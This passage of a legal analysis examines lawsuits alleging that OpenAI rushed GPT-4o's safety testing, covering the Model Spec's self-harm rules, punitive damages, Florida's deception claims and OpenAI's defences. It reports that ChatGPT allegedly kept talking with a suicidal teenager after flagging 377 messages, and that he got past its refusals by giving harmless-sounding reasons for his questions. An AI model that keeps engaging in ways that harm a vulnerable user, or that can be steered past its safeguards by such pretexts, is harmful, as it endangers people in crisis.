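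That would connect the two halves of the case, but the documents only partly support it. The lawyers say OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required a flat refusal whenever suicide came up, but the passage they reproduce is narrower. It covers requests for "inappropriate content", including content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, and suggests a refusal such as "I can't answer that." It contains nothing about a user who simply says that he feels suicidal, and no instruction to end the conversation.

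OpenAI also wrote in August 2025, on the day it was sued, that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and to respond with supportive language. If the company's account is accurate, ChatGPT had stopped flatly refusing users in distress more than a year before GPT-4o's release.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) has a firm rule that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and gives an example in which the assistant refuses to describe methods. Under a separate default on mental health, the assistant should let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, and it should not "change or quit the conversation". The Raines' lawyers quote these words correctly but stop just before the next sentence, which refers readers back to the rule against enabling self-harm.

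The alleged contradiction is weaker than the plaintiffs suggest. Assuming good intentions was a default, while the ban on enabling self-harm was a rule that neither users nor developers could override. OpenAI also did not forbid the model from asking what a user meant, since one of its defaults was to ask clarifying questions when a request was "markedly unclear". But the examples are a Valentine's card and a sports team, and nothing there tells the model to ask questions when an innocent-looking request may hide a danger. The plaintiffs have a point about that gap, though not about the ban.

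The lawyers' passage on contradictory rules omits a sharper conflict in the draft. Under an exception that applies "notwithstanding the rules", the assistant should never refuse to transform or analyse material the user supplied, as long as it adds no significant new information. Read literally, this exception could override the rule on self-harm. Reviewers might have caught the conflict if they had had a few more weeks.

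Even so, GPT-4o may not have had the same flaw at launch as the draft Model Spec. Just before the launch, OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", though it had drawn parts of the document from earlier training guidance. The document may have influenced later versions, but in October 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its models still did not fully reflect the Model Spec.

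The Raines also allege that in February 2025 OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of "disallowed content". The 2024 draft had no list by that name and grouped its self-harm rule with those on information hazards. The February version kept the ban, which the Raines' lawyers themselves quote, and the blogger thezvi lists a rule headed "Do not encourage self-harm" in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The lawyers also quote OpenAI's aim of maximising users' autonomy but omit its qualification, "to the extent it is safe and feasible" (OpenAI, 2025).

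The plaintiffs' reading of the mental health passage is stronger, though. Under the 2024 version, the assistant was to encourage users to seek support. Under the February 2025 version, it was to "gently encourage" them to consider it, and only "when appropriate". OpenAI also changed the instruction that the assistant "should not" change or quit the conversation to "should never". That could matter a good deal for someone talking to ChatGPT for hours a day. But the Raines do not allege that OpenAI wrote the February version in a hurry.

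## How the allegation is used in court and how OpenAI defends itself

When the Raines sued in August 2025, their lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would put on trial whether OpenAI and Altman had rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market to win the AI race. But the family could win several of its claims without proving anything about the tests of May 2024. The allegation matters most to whether OpenAI must pay punitive damages and whether Altman is personally liable.

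### What the Raines have to prove

In the amended complaint of 22 October 2025, the Raines' lawyers at Edelson PC bring seven claims.

| Claim | What the family must prove | What the testing allegation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for a design defect | GPT-4o was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or the risks of its design outweighed the benefits | Very little |
| Strict liability for failure to warn | OpenAI gave no adequate warning of dangers that it knew of, or could have known of given the science of the time | Support for the argument that proper tests would have revealed the dangers |
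| Negligent design | OpenAI did not take reasonable care in designing GPT-4o | A direct example of carelessness |
| Negligent failure to warn | A reasonably careful company would have warned users and parents | The same support as for the strict claim |
| Unfair competition | OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair or fraudulent | Almost nothing. The lawyers rely on misleading marketing and on laws about encouraging suicide and practising psychology without a licence |
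| Wrongful death | OpenAI's wrongful acts caused Adam's death and his parents' loss | Nothing beyond what it adds to the claims above |
| Survival action | Adam could have brought the first five claims himself had he lived | Support for punitive damages |

Strict liability depends on whether a product is defective, regardless of how long or carefully its maker tested it. Edelson PC lists three kinds of defect: conflicting instructions about suicide, the lack of an automatic stop for conversations about self-harm, and features that made users depend on the chatbot. It does not list hurried testing. The product at issue is also the updated version of GPT-4o that Adam used, so a jury could find it defective without hearing about the testing before the May 2024 release.

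However, strict liability applies only to products, and OpenAI may dispute that ChatGPT is one. The family's lawyers seem to expect this, since they describe ChatGPT as a product "and/or product-like software". If the court disagreed with them, the family would have to rely more on negligence, and OpenAI's conduct before the launch would matter more.

In the negligence claims, the lawyers list the rushed testing as one of OpenAI's failures, arguing that a reasonable company would have tested GPT-4o comprehensively before selling it. OpenAI had promised no minimum testing time, so the lawyers would probably need experts to testify about normal practice. The six months reported for GPT-4 would be an obvious comparison. The family must also show that the carelessness was a substantial factor in Adam's death. A jury could accept that OpenAI tested GPT-4o badly and still decide that better tests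 would have made no difference. The lawyers' other examples of negligence, such as the lack of age checks and parental controls, are easier to connect to a 16-year-old user.

Short testing complicates the failure-to-warn claims, because the less OpenAI tested, the less it knew about the danger. The family may therefore have to argue that OpenAI could have found the danger if it had looked. The family's lawyers also say that OpenAI did know about the danger, partly through warnings from its safety team, but the staff complaints that reached the press were about catastrophic risks. The passage on emotional reliance in the GPT-4o system card is probably better evidence, because OpenAI published it a month before Adam began using ChatGPT regularly.

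The Raines want the court to order age verification, parental consent, an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor, among other measures. They do not ask for a minimum testing period before a launch, so OpenAI would not have to test its next model for longer even if they won everything they ask for.

### Punitive damages and Altman's liability

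Punitive damages are meant to punish the defendant and are awarded on top of compensation for the victim. To win them under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the one for the rest of the case. Carelessness isn't enough, but malice includes despicable conduct by someone who knowingly disregards other people's safety. The Raines accuse OpenAI of such conduct.

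This makes the allegation about Altman valuable to the family. If he knew that the testing was insufficient and overruled staff who asked for more, they could point to a conscious decision by a particular person. His rank also matters, because a company generally owes punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in it, authorised it or approved it afterwards. An order from the chief executive would meet that test.

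The 2024 press reports suggest that Murati may have been the one who refused the safety teams more time. If so, the case against Altman himself would be weaker. OpenAI could still owe punitive damages, because Murati, as chief technology officer, was probably senior enough for her decision to count against the company.

The family would also have to show which danger the company consciously disregarded. If staff were worried about biological weapons and political persuasion, then a manager who overruled them ignored those risks, and that is far from showing disregard for a suicidal teenager. OpenAI can add that its employees expected GPT-4o to pass and that it had an earlier version ready to launch. The plaintiffs would answer that a company that treats safety tests as a formality disregards whatever dangers they might find. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes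 a version of this argument, using the compressed testing to support its claim that the defendants "knew their product was dangerous".

The Raines have other evidence of conscious disregard, some of it closer to Adam's death. Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that no safeguard then stopped the conversations or alerted his parents. If OpenAI's records confirm this, they would be better evidence of what the company knew about the danger to him than the hurried week of safety testing eleven months earlier, but they would not show that Altman knew.

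An executive is liable for a company's wrongs only if he personally took part in them, for example by directing or authorising them. The lawyers therefore put a sentence about Altman near the start of each of their first four claims. In the strict liability claims, they say he helped bring GPT-4o to market knowing that the testing was insufficient. In the negligence claims, they say he sped up the launch, overruled the safety team and cut months of testing. When they introduce him as a defendant, they describe his general control over ChatGPT's design and safety policies, but the only specific act they mention is the early launch. If they can't prove his part in it, they will need to show that he took part in some other decision.

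The Post report won't be enough to prove the allegation at trial, because a newspaper's account of what anonymous sources said is hearsay, which courts do not normally accept as proof that the events happened. The family will need internal documents or sworn testimony from people such as Murati and the testers.

### Florida's claim of deception

Florida uses the testing mainly to argue that OpenAI misled the public. In one count of the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI and Altman of "falsely representing that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing" while undermining safety for profit. The count relies on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, under which a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment.

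On this count, Florida has to compare OpenAI's promises with its conduct. It doesn't need to prove that a longer test would have saved a life, which is the hardest part of the Raines' argument. The state can also seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive, which is much easier to prove than malice. The attorney general says ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, so the total penalty could be very large, depending on how a court counts violations.

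Florida's case is weakest on what OpenAI promised, because the public statements it quotes are general, such as OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission". Statements about GPT-4o in particular would help Florida more, such as the launch post's reference to OpenAI's voluntary commitments or a spokesperson's later denial that the company had cut corners. Even then, Florida would have to show that the testing was inadequate, which OpenAI disputes.

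Florida also uses the allegation in more conventional ways. It lists inadequate testing as an unfair practice and as negligence. In its count for gross negligence, it says that Altman personally pushed out GPT-4o "without sufficient safety review". For its strict liability claim, Florida has to describe a safer design that OpenAI could have chosen, and it suggests that OpenAI could have followed its scientists' advice to test. Testing doesn't fit that requirement well, because it is a way of finding flaws rather than a design.

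Florida's demands on the release of future models go further than the Raines'. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, the attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors.

### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said that it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot that he had serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI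 also said that Adam wrote in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

These points all concern causation. If a jury accepts that ChatGPT did not contribute to the death, the claims for that death fail, however badly OpenAI tested GPT-4o. The figure of 100 only partly helps OpenAI, because it also means the conversations continued after ChatGPT had detected the danger many times. The family's lawyers argue that such messages made the system seem safe while it kept talking to suicidal users.

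OpenAI also argues that Adam misused ChatGPT and broke its terms of use. NBC News reported in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* that the company cited a clause in which users agree to use ChatGPT at their "sole risk". Adam's parents say he easily got past the warnings by giving harmless-sounding reasons for his questions.

In California, a manufacturer can use misuse as a defense only if it could not reasonably have foreseen the misuse. The testing allegation could help the family here. Inventing an innocent reason for a question is one of the first things a red teamer would try, so OpenAI will find it hard to call such misuse unforeseeable. The "sole risk" clause also has limits, because California courts do not enforce contract terms that excuse fraud or wilful injury, and Adam was a minor.

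OpenAI's broadest legal defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information somebody else provided. If a user posts a libel on a forum, for example, the victim can sue the user but generally not the forum. The defence is harder to apply to ChatGPT because it composes its own answers. OpenAI could argue that the model responds to a user's words and draws on text other people wrote, but the Raines can reply that OpenAI's product alone produced the sentences Adam read.

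The testing allegation helps the family argue that Section 230 does not apply, because deciding how long to test a product is not publishing. But the alleged harm came from what ChatGPT wrote, so OpenAI can argue that the claim depends on that text, however the family's lawyers describe it.

Edelson, the family's lawyer, complained to NBC News that OpenAI's lawyers "abjectly ignore" the family's most damaging facts, and the first he named was "how GPT-4o was rushed to market without full testing". His account of the filing is not neutral, but OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company's public statement on the case from the same day, does not mention how the company tested GPT-4o. It focuses on Adam's circumstances and on the chats, which it says the original complaint quoted selectively. Silence about the tests would not be an admission, because a defendant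 in California can usually deny all of a complaint's allegations in a single sentence and leave the plaintiff to prove them.

OpenAI has raised further defences in the lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University by a gunman who had used ChatGPT. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss one of these suits, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. It has also invoked the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The widow of one victim replied that this does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

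The *Madison Askins complaint* (2026), from another plaintiff, connects the same shooting to a different claim about testing. It alleges that OpenAI had reduced safety testing of its models in the days and months before the attack. Those cuts would have come in late 2024 or early 2025, well after the launch of GPT-4o, which fits the Financial Times article of April 2025 better than the Post report. The two claims would need separate proof.

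### The coordinated proceeding in California

In November 2025, seven other groups of plaintiffs asked California's courts to handle their cases and the Raines' together. Their lawyers, from the Social Media Victims Law Center, Tech Justice Law Project and the Lanier Law Firm, pointed out that the eight cases involved the same defendants and the same version of ChatGPT. They expected to search terabytes of data and question many witnesses, and wanted to avoid contradictory rulings. All eight groups alleged that OpenAI had sold ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing.

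OpenAI and Altman supported the request, while Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another case, opposed it. The judge did not record their reasons. The Raines had sued first and already had OpenAI's answer, so they probably had the most to lose from waiting for the other cases.

Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), he brought twelve cases into what is now the coordinated proceeding, JCCP 5431, and recommended that it be heard in San Francisco. He also paused all twelve cases until a judge was appointed to run the proceeding. During the pause, neither side could ask the court to settle disputes over evidence or continue any challenge to the complaints. Their lawyers only had to keep negotiating over outstanding evidence requests.

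Because of this pause, the family could not for a time ask a judge to make OpenAI hand over the internal records they need to prove the testing allegation. Coordination may help in the longer run, since all the plaintiffs could use the same documents and depositions about GPT-4o's launch.

So far, the public dispute over documents in the Raine case has been about Adam's chats with ChatGPT. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal and said in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. The transcripts can show how ChatGPT answered him but not how long it was tested.

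### Federal and state cases

*Lyons v. OpenAI* is a separate case in federal court. On 13 April 2026 the judge declined to pause it and did not rule on the merits. The plaintiff may therefore be able to seek evidence from OpenAI without waiting for the California state courts.

Florida sued in state court on 1 June 2026, and the case then moved to federal court. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported on 14 September that a federal judge had returned it. The dispute was over which court should hear the state's claims, which the attorney general had deliberately brought only under Florida law.

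Eight more states sued on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe separate complaints that share lawyers and long identical passages. Like Florida, these states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states also accuse OpenAI of hurrying from one model release to the next without testing enough, but do not mention the single week in May 2024. Iowa's separate count about testing concerns autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

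The broader version may be easier to prove, because the states can draw on several launches and don't have to show what Altman decided about one of them. It also makes the details of GPT-4o's launch less important to their case.

On the same day, Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four private suits in San Francisco on behalf of James Gates, Garrett Works, Mariah Hill and Mathias Habib. When it announced three of them, Tech Justice Law (2026) accused OpenAI of negligence that caused the death of a 15-year-old and harmed people's mental health. The organisation expects all four to join the coordinated proceeding, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

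None of the rulings in California, in *Lyons*, or in Florida decided whether OpenAI rushed the testing of GPT-4o or whether Altman overruled his staff. A ruling on OpenAI's request to dismiss the shooting suit would not decide these questions either, because the judge would assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and consider only whether they amount to a valid claim.
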